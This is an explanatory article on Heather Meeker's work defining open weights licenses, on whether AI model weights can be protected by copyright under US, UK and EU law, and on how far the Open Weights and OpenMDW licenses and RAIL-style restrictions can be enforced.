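# Heather Meeker on copyright and the licensing of AI model weights

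## What Meeker means by open weights

Heather Meeker is an American technology lawyer known for her work on open source licensing, which lets anyone use, change and pass on a piece of software. Since 2023 she has argued that an AI model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are not software and need license terms of their own. Companies now offer the weights of many capable models for download, under licenses that range from a few lines granting permission to long lists of forbidden uses. People in the field disagree about which of these licenses should be called "open", and courts have had little chance to decide how far any of them can be enforced.

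Meeker came to the subject as a drafter of software licenses. According to Stanford Law School's *Heather Meeker*, a conference biography, she was the primary drafter of the Elastic License 2.0 and was on the core drafting team for the Mozilla Public License 2.0 and the PolyForm licenses. The Mozilla license is open source, while the Elastic and PolyForm licenses restrict what users may do. Her handbook, *Open (Source) for Business*, is in its fourth edition. In 2023 she was a partner at Tech Law Partners and also, according to Southern California Linux Expo's *Heather Meeker*, a general partner at OSS Capital, a venture fund for young companies that build businesses on open source. OSS Capital launched the Open Weights project that June. Such a fund gains from a standard its companies can rely on, and this interest may bear on the project's appeals for speed.

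### Weights, copyright and licenses

A neural network turns its input into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and produces an output such as the most likely next word. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by, and they start out random. During training, a program feeds the network examples, measures the error in each output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After many rounds, the developer saves the weights in a file, which for a large model contains billions of numbers that no person chose individually. Running the model also requires inference code, which is ordinary software that does the calculations.

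Copyright protects original expression that an author has fixed in some lasting form, such as a novel, a photograph or the source code of a program. It does not protect facts, ideas or methods. The owner can forbid others to copy, adapt or distribute the work, and a copyright license is the owner's permission to do those things, usually on conditions. Someone who copies outside that permission infringes, even if they never agreed to anything. A contract, by contrast, binds only those who accepted it, but it can include promises about material that copyright does not cover.

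A lawsuit over open source code does not have to claim copyright infringement. In *Open Source Software Licensing in Our Brave New World*, a set of slides for corporate lawyers, Meeker (2023) described a suit that the nonprofit Software Freedom Conservancy brought against the television maker Vizio over open source code in smart TVs. The Conservancy did not claim infringement, and none of the code's authors was a party.

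Open source licenses are broadly either permissive or copyleft. A permissive license, such as the MIT License, allows nearly every use and requires little more than a notice. A copyleft license, such as the GNU General Public License, also requires anyone who distributes a modified version to do so under the same terms and provide the source code.

### Why separate terms

Both families are based on the four freedoms of free software listed in Meeker's slides. Users may run the program for any purpose (freedom 0), study and change it (1), redistribute copies (2) and distribute their modified versions (3). Freedoms 1 and 3 require access to the source code, because that is the form in which a programmer can read, alter and rebuild the program.

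Weights have no human-readable form; the file contains only large matrices of numbers. In June 2023, OSS Capital wrote in *Open Weights*, the project's introduction on GitHub, that people can run and distribute weights, but that studying and modifying them is "non-trivial, or functionally impossible". Freedoms 0 and 2 therefore carry over to weights with little trouble, while freedoms 1 and 3 are hard or impossible to exercise. Meeker had written in her slides two months earlier that machine learning models "are not software" and that nobody had yet defined what "open" meant for them.

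The part of this claim about modification is too strong. Developers routinely fine-tune published weights, which means training them further on new examples, and the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the nonprofit that approves open source licenses, says open weights allow this. The AI critic Gary Marcus makes a more accurate distinction in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, where he wrote that a user can adapt a released model but cannot rebuild it or investigate it at will. Meeker's distinction still holds in this narrower form, because people change a model by adjusting its numbers and testing the output, rather than by understanding and editing instructions as they would with a program.

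According to a later revision of the introduction, Open-Weights' *Open Weights*, the project has published a permissive license but plans no copyleft one because copyleft would not translate well to weights. The text doesn't explain further, but a plausible reason, inferred from the rest of it, is that copyleft obliges a distributor to hand over source code, and weights have none. OSI does consider copyleft possible for AI, since its definition of open source AI allows terms that require modified versions to stay under the original terms.

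### The 2023 definition

Meeker announced the project to define open weights on her blog, in *Toward an Open Weights Definition*. The definition was meant to follow the four freedoms closely while being specific to weights. Its two central commitments were freedom 0, which is the right to use something for any purpose, and the open source rule against discriminating between users or fields of use. A license that lets anyone download a model but forbids using it for, say, medical advice violates both.

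She wrote that a definition had to settle both the terms for the person receiving the weights and the disclosures the licensor must make before the weights count as open. She called the second the most difficult challenge, and her post did not list the required disclosures. For software, disclosing the source code is enough, because it gives the recipient what the programmer had. Nobody can tell from a weights file alone how it was produced, so a definition that requires more than the file has to specify what else the licensor must disclose, such as the network's architecture, the training code, the data, or some description of them. Each added requirement makes the weights easier to understand but excludes more models from the definition.

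The project's definition deliberately leaves out ethics and human rights, privacy, and the clearing of rights in training data. Meeker's first reason was that these subjects would take a long time to work out, while developers and users were choosing models without any agreed standard. The project's introduction adds that, in principle, license terms are a poor tool for such problems. Both texts suggest that people who want limits on AI turn to legislatures or write their own ethical licenses.

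Meeker's April slides suggest reasons for this, though she did not tie them to the definition. They reproduce the use restrictions of a Responsible AI License (RAIL), a kind of model license that permits free use except for a list of forbidden purposes. The list includes harming minors, spreading falsehoods to hurt others, and interpreting medical results. She objected that ethics vary across time and cultures while "license terms are forever", and that a licensor may have only copyright remedies, which she described as economic. As for training data, a licensor can give away only its own rights, so a weight license cannot clear the claims of a photographer whose pictures went into the training set.

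Although the definition left out ethics, licenses with ethical restrictions got their own category in a scheme that Sijbrandij (2023) published that month in *AI weights are not open "source"*. The scheme, drawn up with Meeker's input, sorts licenses into proprietary, collaborator, available, ethical and open. "Collaborator" covered Meta's first LLaMA model, which selected researchers could download, and "available" covered weights that anyone could have for noncommercial use. "Ethical" covered RAIL licenses, and "open" covered only licenses without use restrictions.

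In the 2023 introduction, OSS Capital wrote that governments were unlikely to produce useful standards and might outlaw innovation because they saw AI as a threat to their power. The later revision drops that last claim and says the definition may need another look if regulators reach a consensus.

### The 2026 interview

Three years later, Meeker returned to the question in *Why Open Source AI Is Having Its Moment*, an August 31 episode of Stanford Law School's podcast *AI Sidebar* (2026). She began by explaining that a model has no source code in the sense that a phone app does, because the app is a machine-readable translation of code that people wrote and a model isn't translated from anything. She then split "open source AI" into the questions of whether the training software is available, what rights the user has in the weights, and what data, or information about the data, the user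 gets.

She regards the first as the easy part, because developers build almost all AI with open source software, and the third as the obstacle. Open weights belong to the second. In her account, weights can be open in a legal sense, meaning that neither intellectual property law nor any other body of law stops users from doing as they like with them. Having the weights does not let a person see how the model works. She added that people who say "open weights" sometimes mean that full freedom and sometimes only that the download is free of charge. A free download can come with a ban on commercial use, so a company's lawyer learns almost nothing from hearing that weights are open in that sense.

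Her position was the same as in 2023, but she was less confident in the vocabulary. She also thought weights might not stay opaque. She said researchers are trying to unpack models and that success "could change everything", because outsiders could then inspect an open model. If they succeed, much of the original case for separating weights from source code will weaken.

When asked whether any company offers a truly open source language model, Meeker said that several models have licenses granting unrestricted rights, but that she knew of none she would call fully open source, because of the data. Taken literally, this is doubtful, because Marcus names Olmo, from the research institute AllenAI, and Nvidia's Nemotron as models released with weights, training data and recipes. But Meeker had said earlier in the interview that providing all the data is probably impossible in practice for most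 of the models "that anybody cares about using". Her remark fits the evidence much better as a judgment about popular models.

### Describing the data or handing it over

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) has written the most detailed answer to the disclosure problem that Meeker left open in 2023. Version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition, finished in late 2024, requires a developer to release the complete code for training and running the system, the parameters (including weights), and "data information", which means enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. The developer must describe all the training data, including where it came from and how the developer selected, labeled and filtered it, and must list every public dataset and every dataset that others can obtain from third parties, even for a fee. The developer does not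 have to release the data itself.

According to TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) first pushed for the training data to be available, then compromised by accepting documentation where developers cannot share the data. OSI has defended this compromise by pointing to copyright exceptions in the European Union, Japan and Singapore that permit text and data mining for AI training. A developer there may lawfully train on works that it has no right to redistribute, so requiring the data would exclude models trained on such works, even if their developers wanted to be open.

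The security expert Bruce Schneier rejects the compromise. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, he argued that training data programs a neural network, so the data is the source code, and a definition that allows secret data makes no sense. His argument is strong when it comes to checking a model, because outsiders need the data to try to repeat the training and look for what went wrong, while a description only lets them build something similar. It is weaker when it comes to modification, the other purpose of source code, because people who want to change a model usually start from its weights rather than the raw data.

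The quarrel comes from three different views of what counts as "source" in a trained model. Schneier thinks it is the data. OSI thinks it is the "preferred form" for making modifications, which combines code, parameters and data information. Meeker thinks a trained model has no source. Her answer avoids forcing an old word onto a new object, but it leaves her without a ready test for how much disclosure is enough. In the interview, she set out the choice between providing data and describing it but didn't take a side.

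### What "open" covers in practice

In late May 2026 the G7 governments published their own typology, which ranks models in tiers from "Open Source AI with Open Data" at the top down to weights alone. The lower tiers depend on licensing. As the Open Source Initiative explains them, a model under an open source license has "Open Weights", while one under a proprietary license has only "Weights Available". This is close to Meeker's 2023 proposal on freedom of use, though it came from governments, the group her project trusted least. It does not address her other demand, for license terms written for weights, because a developer can earn the "Open Weights" label with an ordinary software license.

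The analyst firm RedMonk then sorted a sample of models by these tiers in *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* (June 2, 2026). It found 28 closed models and 40 with downloadable weights. Half of the 40 had an OSI-approved license. None met the G7's conditions for open source AI, with or without open data.

The zero partly reflects the choice of sample. RedMonk left out Olmo and Pythia, which come with data, code and weights, because they do not compete with the leading models. It had compiled the list two weeks earlier for *Open and Closed* (2026), a comparison of benchmark scores. That post's disclosure note lists only thirteen developers, three of them RedMonk clients. The 68 models therefore include several versions from each company, so one company's licensing habits can enter the count many times. The figures describe prominent commercial models fairly well but provide little information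 about other models.

RedMonk also changed its labels between the two posts. In May, "open weight" meant a model whose license restricts use, with Meta's Llama as the main example, and "fully open" meant a model with an OSI-approved license. In June, following the G7, "open weights" meant models with an OSI-approved license. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies "open-weight" to any model whose weights people can download, whatever the license. Whether Llama counts as open-weight therefore depends on the definition. Its status under Meeker's definition is inferred from the restrictions in its license.

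| Usage | What "open weights" requires | Llama included? |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Weights anyone can download | Yes |
| Meeker, 2023 | A license that allows use for any purpose | No |
| RedMonk, May 2026 | Downloadable weights with some restrictions on use | Yes |
| G7, and RedMonk in June 2026 | An open source license | No |

Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* reports, from Mozilla's data, that five of the ten most-used open models have an OSI-approved license, the same share as RedMonk found. Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* describes a broader look at Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, which found that about half the models had no license at all. Someone who downloads one of those models has no permission if copyright covers weights, but may not need any if it doesn't. OSI's definition allows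 for the second possibility, since it states that parameters "may be free by their nature".

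## Whether trained weights are protected by copyright

### How far Meeker's premises reach

In her April 2023 slides, Meeker described a machine learning model as "a collection of weights (probabilities)", such as the chance that a certain phrase comes next. This is loose, because the network calculates probabilities from the weights and the user's input. She used the description to defend AI developers against the owners of training data. She reasoned that copyright does not cover short phrases or stock elements, so training a model probably copies nothing that the law protects.

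Whether the developer then owns a copyright in the weights is a separate question. Meeker did not answer it in the slides, her 2023 blog post, the Open Weights project's introduction, the updates she has posted for the fourth edition of her handbook, or the 2026 interview.

Meeker's premises suggest that copyright does not protect trained weights, but they do not prove it. Her premise that models are not software does little to settle the question, because copyright also covers novels and maps, and the US statute counts works written in numbers as literary works. The premise does weaken the argument that weights are protected as a kind of compiled program, because, as she told Stanford Law School, a model has no source code behind it. If weights only record how words tend to follow one another, one could easily infer that they are facts, which nobody can own, but Meeker did not draw that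 inference. Her objection that ethical licensors may have only copyright remedies even seems to assume a copyright in something, though she was also discussing licenses for ordinary software.

### Fixation and originality

Weights easily meet the requirement that a work be fixed, because the developer saves them in a file that others can copy and reload.

Originality means that the author created the work independently and with at least a little creativity. The Supreme Court set that standard in *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a dispute over a telephone directory, and held that hard work alone does not qualify a work for copyright. The cost of a training run therefore does not make the weights original. A developer who starts from random numbers has not copied the final weights from anybody, so independence is rarely a problem. It is harder to show that the weights are creative and that a person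 supplied the creativity.

### Who wrote the numbers

Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, make the most detailed case against protection. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), they point out that developers have a good deal of control over how a model behaves but almost none over its individual weights, which the training process sets.

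They build on rules that the US Copyright Office issued in March 2023 for works containing AI-generated material. Under these rules, a human must have had "creative control" over the work and "actually formed" the traditional elements of authorship. The Office compared prompting an AI system to giving instructions to a commissioned artist. If a user asks for a poem about copyright in Shakespeare's style, the system picks the rhymes and words, so the user is not the author.

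Henderson and Lemley think a developer has no more control over the result than that user does. To give a model a particular political outlook, for example, researchers gather texts that express it and train the model until its answers shift, but the training algorithm sets the values of the weights.

The comparison is persuasive, but the Office wrote its rules for things like texts, pictures and music, and Henderson and Lemley extend them to weights by analogy. The Office has also accepted human arrangement of machine-made parts. It first refused and then registered an entirely AI-generated image, "A Single Piece of American Cheese", after the applicant showed how much control went into placing each piece, according to Daily Journal's *Courts grapple with copyright limits as AI training lawsuits surge*. A developer who edited weights by hand might rely on that decision. Researchers can make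 precise edits of this kind, as Henderson and Lemley acknowledge, but the edits affect only some of a model's behavior, and training produces the rest.

The best-known court decision on AI authorship leaves the developer's main argument open. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture made by a system he had built, the Creativity Machine. He listed the machine as sole author and himself as owner, according to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's summary, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. The Copyright Office refused, and in March 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal. IPWatchdog's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Human Authorship Requirement in Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) quotes the court's holding that the Copyright Act makes "humanity a necessary condition for authorship".

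That rules out a copyright whose only author is a training algorithm. A company that wanted to protect its weights would instead name its engineers as the authors, on the theory that they built and ran the training program. Thaler similarly argued that he made the picture by making the machine, but the court found that he had waived the argument, as Bloomberg Government's *Denial of Copyright to AI 'Author' Affirmed by D.C. Circuit* (2025) reports. The law firm Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman's *Human Intelligence Still Required for Copyright Authorship, Circuit Court Rules* calls this the crucial question the court left undecided. The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on March 2, 2026, without comment, according to Bomboy's *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (2026).

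### Methods and systems

Section 102(b) of the Copyright Act excludes any "procedure, process, system, method of operation" from protection, whatever form it takes. Henderson and Lemley argue that this exclusion covers weights because they are in effect the procedure by which a model turns input into output.

Henderson and Lemley also see a difficulty with the argument from function. In most of the software cases they rely on, the defendant copied one functional element, such as a program's interface, and wrote the rest afresh, whereas someone who downloads a model copies the whole file. Courts treat the literal copying of object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes, as infringement, even though people cannot read it. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code derives from a program that a person wrote, while weights do not. This is a good reply, but it depends on human authorship,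 so the argument from function adds less than it first appears to.

A related doctrine, called merger, denies protection when an idea can take only one form or very few. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?*, a blog post on EU law, applies it to weights because each weight is a simple instruction that only a number can express. This may be true of a single weight but is doubtful for a whole file. If an engineer swaps two neurons in the same layer, along with their connections, the file changes but the model behaves exactly as before. Two training runs from different random starting points also produce very different numbers, often with similar performance. The same ability can therefore take many forms. However, a developer claiming copyright faces the difficulty that no person chooses among these forms, since the outcome depends on random starting values and the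 order in which the program feeds in the examples.

### The case for protection

A lawyer for the developer could start with *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), in which the Supreme Court upheld the copyright in a photograph of Oscar Wilde. A camera had made the image, but the photographer had posed Wilde and arranged the costume and the light.

AI developers make far more choices than that. They select and filter the training data, decide how much of it should be code or conversation, design the network, and adjust settings such as how far each error moves the weights. They write example answers to shape how the model responds, compare several versions, and release the one they like best. Another team with the same budget would produce a different model. On this view, the training algorithm is a tool, like the camera, and the people who direct it are the authors. Wolters Kluwer argues more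 briefly that high-level control over training could be enough.

The argument works best for a small model that one person has fine-tuned on material they wrote or chose with care. For a large general model, the link between the choices and the resulting weights is weak. Wilde's photographer could roughly foresee the picture, but no engineer can foresee a matrix of weights or make much sense of it afterward. Wolters Kluwer expects that two copyright scholars, Ginsburg and Budiardjo, would call such weights "authorless". Many of the choices are also technical methods, which section 102(b) excludes from copyright protection.

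The developer's other main argument is that weights resemble compiled code, which copyright protects even though it is also a long string of numbers that people can't read. If being numerical and unreadable disqualified weights, most commercial software would lose its protection too. But a compiler translates something a programmer wrote, and training has no such original. The developer could answer that the training data is the source code, as Bruce Schneier argues in the debate over open source AI. That would restore the comparison, but other people wrote nearly all of the data, so the developer would be claiming a copyright in a translation of their work.

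Developers might also claim copyright in the dataset as a compilation, since copyright can cover a creative selection of material that belongs to others. Henderson and Lemley doubt that automated filtering of a web crawl is creative enough, though deliberate, individual filtering decisions might be. Meeker's handbook updates include a January 2026 case in Delaware that she thought had implications for compilation copyrights in open source code. In that case, a company that compiles packages of open source Python software failed to stop Airbus from using its product while the case is pending. Even a valid copyright in a dataset would do little to protect the weights, because a court would first have to find the two substantially similar.

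Henderson and Lemley consider another way to claim copyright in weights, in which a developer trains a model to memorize text the developer owns and then argues that the weights store that text. They expect companies to avoid this argument because copyright owners are making it against them. Copyright probably does protect the inference code that comes with a model, but users can run the same weights with other software.

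For large models, the case against protection is stronger than the case for it under current US law, mainly because of the authorship requirement. No court appears to have tested it. In September 2026, RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* still described the question as unsettled. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* reports that courts in London and Munich have reached opposite conclusions about whether weights can contain copies of training works, but those rulings concern other people's rights in the training works rather than the developer's rights in the weights.

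### British and European alternatives

Under section 9(3) of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author of a computer-generated literary work, meaning one with no human author, is the person who made the arrangements necessary for its creation. A company that assembles the data, rents the computers and starts the training fits that description well. But the work must still be original, and British courts look for the author's own intellectual creation, which is hard to find in something that by definition no human created. In December 2024 the UK government opened a consultation that included the option of abolishing the rule. The London court in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* did not test the rule, because it asked only whether the model was an "infringing copy". That case was on appeal in February 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *World Map Copyright Cases*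 (2026).

The European Union has a separate right for databases, which requires a substantial investment but no creativity. It lasts 15 years, and a substantial new investment in the contents can start a new term. The holder can stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of the database. Wolters Kluwer argues that a weights file could qualify. The EU's Court of Justice defines a database as a collection of independent materials, arranged systematically, that people can access individually. It has read this definition broadly enough to include a topographical map.

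There are two serious obstacles. First, each item in a database must have some value apart from the others, and a single weight means nothing outside its network. Second, the investment must go into obtaining, checking or presenting existing material. The court has ruled that money spent creating new material does not count, and training looks very much like creation. Wolters Kluwer replies that the weights in some sense already exist in the training data and that training only organizes them, which stretches the ordinary meaning of the words. Only people and companies based in the EU can hold the right, so it could help the French developer Mistral but not Meta or Alibaba.

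### Trade secrets

Trade secret law offers simpler protection to companies that keep their weights private. It covers information that is valuable because competitors do not know it, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. It requires neither a human author nor originality, so weights on a company's own servers easily qualify. Customers who use the model online never receive the file. The company can sue an employee who takes the weights, a hacker who steals them, or a rival who acquires them knowing that they were stolen.

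Publishing the weights ends this protection, because a file anyone can download is no longer secret. The developer can still keep its training data and methods secret, which gives it a commercial reason to resist the fuller disclosure that some definitions of open source AI require.

If the file leaks, the person who leaked it remains liable, but the owner may be unable to stop strangers from using it once it has spread. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court threw out an order against a man who had posted a program for unlocking DVDs, because the program was probably already so widely available that it was no longer a secret.

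### The LLaMA takedowns

Meta faced these limits with its first LLaMA model. Someone leaked the weights within weeks of the model's release to researchers in early 2023. On March 20, an agent for Meta sent GitHub a takedown notice against llama-dl, a repository that helped people download the model. The notice claimed copyright in "LLaMA" as a whole, without separating the weights from the code.

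Such notices work under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which shields a website from liability for its users' infringement if it promptly removes material that a copyright owner reports. No judge checks beforehand that the copyright exists. The user can send a counter-notice stating, under penalty of perjury, a good faith belief that the removal was a mistake. Unless the copyright owner then sues, the website must restore the material within 10 to 14 business days to keep its protection from a claim by the user.

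A counter-notice forces the company to defend its copyright in court or let the material return. For LLaMA, Meta would have needed to identify human authors and show what they had expressed in the numbers. According to Henderson and Lemley, people who received the notices began to contest them, copies kept spreading, and Meta eventually gave up. This is only weak evidence that Meta doubted its copyright, because by then it could not have recalled the file even if it had won, and if it had lost, every user would have learned that the weights were free to copy.

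Anyone who downloads Llama from Meta's official repositories must now accept the license first. Meta may therefore have a contract claim even if it has no copyright in the weights, though Henderson and Lemley doubt that many such claims would succeed.

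## What a license on weights can enforce

### The Open Weights Permissive License

The project that Meeker announced in 2023 also published a license, the *Open Weights Permissive License Version 1.0.0*, preserved in ScanCode LicenseDB. The text carries no author's name, so it is best read as the project's work rather than Meeker's own statement. The first of its four short clauses covers neural networks and other models, along with any software, data or other material that the licensor designates.

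The second clause lets the recipient do everything that "would otherwise infringe" the licensor's intellectual property rights. It gives copyright, patents and trade secrets as examples and excludes trademarks and publicity rights. This wording works whether or not copyright covers weights, because it grants permission only where the recipient would need it. Since the listed rights are only examples, the grant should also cover the European database right.

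Under the third clause, anyone who passes on the material in a way that "requires the license granted above" must tell the recipient about the license. If no right covers the weights, nobody needs a license to share them, so the duty appears not to apply. This is an inference, since the project does not explain the wording. The clause also lets people who modify the material choose their own terms. That is easy to apply to a program, where a reader can tell old lines from new ones, but harder to apply to weights, because fine-tuning can change every number in the file.

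Several signs suggest that the text is an unfinished draft. The fourth clause, which disclaims liability, has the wording "the license will not be liable", where the drafter must have meant the licensor. The notice clause allows a distributor to give a web address instead of including the license, but the address is still marked "URL TBD". The grant refers to "that contributor's" rights, although no contributor appears earlier. That phrase probably comes from the Blue Oak Model License, a short software license with a very similar grant from each contributor. Meeker had recommended the Blue Oak Council, which publishes that license, in her April 2023 slides. A court would probably interpret the text as intended despite these errors, but a company's lawyers would want them fixed.

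### OpenMDW

The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts large open source projects, has a more finished license for the same purpose, called OpenMDW (Open Model, Data and Weights). It released the first version in 2025 and the current version, 1.1, on May 28, 2026 (Linux Foundation, 2026). That August, Michael Dolan, who runs the foundation's legal programs, submitted version 1.1 on its behalf to the Open Source Initiative for approval (Dolan, *For Approval*, 2026).

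OpenMDW lets people "deal in the Model Materials without restriction" under all copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights. The materials are the model and any code, data and documentation the developer supplies under the license. This grant also works whichever rights turn out to exist. Dolan himself doubts that copyright is one of them, telling TechTarget that a weights file is "basically data" and contains no copyrightable works.

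OpenMDW has a firmer notice requirement than the Open Weights license. Anyone who distributes any part of the materials must keep the license text and the applicable notices, with no exception for people who need no permission. OpenMDW also provides that people accept its terms by exercising the rights it grants. If copyright doesn't protect the weights, a developer could argue that this clause creates a contract, but the argument is weak because a recipient could reply that there were no rights to exercise.

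A recipient who sues anyone, claiming that the materials infringe a patent or copyright, loses the license unless the other side sued first. Version 1.0 covered only patent suits. Dolan defended adding copyright suits, arguing that nobody should use a model under a license while asking a court to declare it unlawful, and that developers mostly face copyright claims. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, told TechTarget that some people in open source may think this goes too far, because they object to the use of open source code as training data. He saw no compelling reason to choose OpenMDW over the standard Apache 2.0 license. The threat of losing the license is also limited, because if Dolan is right about weights, a plaintiff can keep using them and gives up only the permissions for the accompanying code and documentation and for any patents.

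Participants in the review also disagreed about a paragraph that makes recipients "solely responsible" for clearing other people's rights in the materials. The lawyer Pamela Chestek (2026) warned in the same thread that a licensor could treat this as a duty. Nobody can clear the rights in training data that the developer has not disclosed. A developer facing a lawsuit over a customer's use could therefore declare the customer's license terminated, and the customer might lose a whole business. Dolan replied that the paragraph only allocates risk and contains no command such as "you shall clear". He argued that if it imposed duties, every user would have to investigate a model before running it.

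Dolan's reading is more natural, but the risk remains. OpenMDW grants its rights "subject to your compliance with this agreement", and in a lawsuit the licensor would usually be a model developer, who might not share the foundation's view. Deleting the paragraph would lose little, because the license already disclaims all warranties.

According to Dolan, NVIDIA had put 19 models under version 1.1 of OpenMDW by August 2026. In *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (2026), the license's promoters counted 48 groups of models from 12 groups of publishers under either version.

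### Why restrictions need more than permissions

If a court ruled that nobody owns trained weights, people using models under either license could carry on as before, and the developer would lose little more than the credit in the notices. But copyleft terms and use restrictions impose obligations that recipients might prefer to refuse. To enforce them, a developer needs either a right to withhold the weights or a promise from the recipient.

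Open source licenses normally rely on copyright, as Henderson and Lemley explain. But if no copyright covers the weights, people don't need permission to use them, so the threat of losing it has no effect. This may be another reason Open-Weights plans no copyleft license, though the project does not mention it. A drafter could get around the lack of source code by requiring people to publish their modified weights, but nobody could enforce that requirement without a copyright or a contract.

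### One model and two users

Suppose a lab releases a model under a RAIL-type license that forbids medical advice and requires anyone who shares the model to pass the restrictions on. Ana clicks "I agree", downloads the weights and starts a service that interprets blood tests. Ben gets the same file from a mirror site, where somebody uploaded it without the license, and starts a similar service. According to Henderson and Lemley, people regularly re-upload models with the license changed or missing.

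The lab sues both of them in the United States. The likely results below are inferences from court decisions about software and websites, since no court appears to have decided such a case about weights.

| | If copyright covers the weights | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, who accepted the license | A contract claim; an infringement claim is doubtful | A contract claim, unless copyright law preempts it |
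| Ben, who accepted nothing | An infringement claim for copying the file | Probably no claim |

### If copyright covers the weights

A copyright license can contain both conditions and promises, which lawyers call covenants. A condition limits the permission, so a person who breaks it is copying without permission and infringes the copyright, while a person who breaks a promise has only breached a contract.

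In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a company had copied files from an open source program for model railroads and left out the credits and notices that the license required. The Federal Circuit, an appeals court, held that these terms were enforceable conditions, so the programmer could sue for copyright infringement. The words "provided that" in the license helped persuade the court. OpenMDW's phrase "subject to your compliance" also reads like a condition. The Open Weights license says only that a distributor "must inform" the recipient, which a court could treat as a promise.

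In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, added that breaking a license term infringes copyright only if the violation involves one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or distribution. Blizzard, the maker of the game World of Warcraft, forbade players to use bots, programs that play automatically. The court held that players who used bots broke the terms but did not infringe, because their violation did not involve any of those rights.

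Copyright gives an owner no control over medical advice, so under *MDY* the lab probably has only a contract claim against Ana, even if it owns a copyright in the weights. The lab could reply that running a model copies the weights into memory. But playing a game also copies the game into memory, and the court did not want copyright owners to turn any conduct they disliked into infringement. A court in another part of the country might be more receptive to the lab's argument.

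If Ana shared a fine-tuned version without the restrictions, the lab would have a better case. Distribution is one of a copyright holder's exclusive rights, so the duty to pass on the terms could be a true condition of the license, as the notice requirements were in *Jacobsen*.

Ben never agreed to anything, but he copied the file, which requires permission. If he relies on the license, he has to accept its restrictions, and the lab can treat him like Ana. If he rejects the license, his download infringed the copyright. The lab can also sue whoever uploaded the file to the mirror without the license.

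### If copyright does not cover the weights

The lab now needs a contract, which requires assent. The Ninth Circuit has sorted online agreements into three kinds, as Henderson and Lemley explain. Terms that visitors must click a box to accept bind them, but terms posted somewhere on a site do not. A notice near a sign-in button, warning that use is subject to terms, falls in between. Ana clicked to accept, so she has a contract. A license file that merely sits beside the weights in a repository looks more like terms posted on a site, and a lab that relies on it may have trouble showing that anyone agreed.

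Ana's next defense is preemption. The Copyright Act displaces state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims, and most courts ask whether a claim includes an extra element that changes its nature. This test still applies if the lab concedes that copyright does not protect its weights. Henderson and Lemley note that courts often preempt claims over uncopyrightable material too, because otherwise a company could use a contract to control material that copyright law deliberately left free.

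Two appeals courts have disagreed on whether license terms can be enforced when copyright does not protect the licensed material. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a man bought a telephone directory on CD-ROM and sold access to its listings online, although the terms in the box allowed only noncommercial use. The Seventh Circuit assumed that copyright did not protect the listings but enforced the terms anyway, reasoning that a contract binds only the parties to it, unlike copyright, which applies against everyone.

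In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the Second Circuit reached the opposite conclusion. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms of service. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court held that copyright law preempted the claim because Genius was using a contract to control copying. Henderson and Lemley report that many courts follow *ProCD*, but that the Second and Sixth Circuits, and perhaps the Ninth, do not.

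The ban on medical advice has a fair chance in either camp, because it limits what Ana does with the model rather than whether she may copy it. Henderson and Lemley make a similar point about terms against unauthorized professional advice, which a court could see as protecting public safety. A duty to attach the license to every copy is closer to the claim that failed in *Genius*. That duty is easier to enforce than the ban if the weights are under copyright, but harder if they are not.

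A newer argument threatens both terms. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal trial judge in California held that copyright law preempted X's claims against a company that had scraped public posts. The judge objected that X was using mass terms of service to build a private copyright system for material it did not own. Henderson and Lemley think this reasoning could also apply to responsible-use terms, but they believe courts should not apply it to terms that protect the public rather than the developer's business.

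Even if the lab wins against Ana, its damages may be small. Contract damages compensate the party who received the promise, and the lab loses little when somebody misreads a blood test. A judge could order Ana to stop if money would be inadequate, but the lab would have to show that its own interests justify the order.

The lab has almost no legal recourse against Ben. The court in *ProCD* remarked that a person who found the disc on the street would not be bound by the terms in the box, and Ben is in the same position. The lab might have a claim against the person who uploaded the file, if it can identify them and prove they accepted the license. Henderson and Lemley add that courts dislike restrictions that follow a product to later owners, and that there is probably no property here for a restriction to attach to.

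### Meeker's objections to ethical licenses

In her 2023 slides, Meeker described the flow-down requirements of Stable Diffusion's license, which are duties to pass the restrictions on to later users, as "unclear". The lawyer Kyle Mitchell had examined similar wording that January in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*. The license he read required anyone who shared the model to include the restrictions as an "enforceable provision", but did not specify who could enforce them. Mitchell considered a case in which a company improves a model and one of its users harasses someone with it. He could not tell whether the victim, the company or the original developer could sue. He also could not tell whether a duty to "require" compliance obliged the company to take violators to court.

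The RAIL Initiative, the group behind this family of licenses, says in its published guidance that if a company fine-tunes a RAIL-licensed model into a commercial chatbot, its contract with customers must contain at least the same restrictions. The guidance does not explain who may sue a customer who ignores those restrictions.

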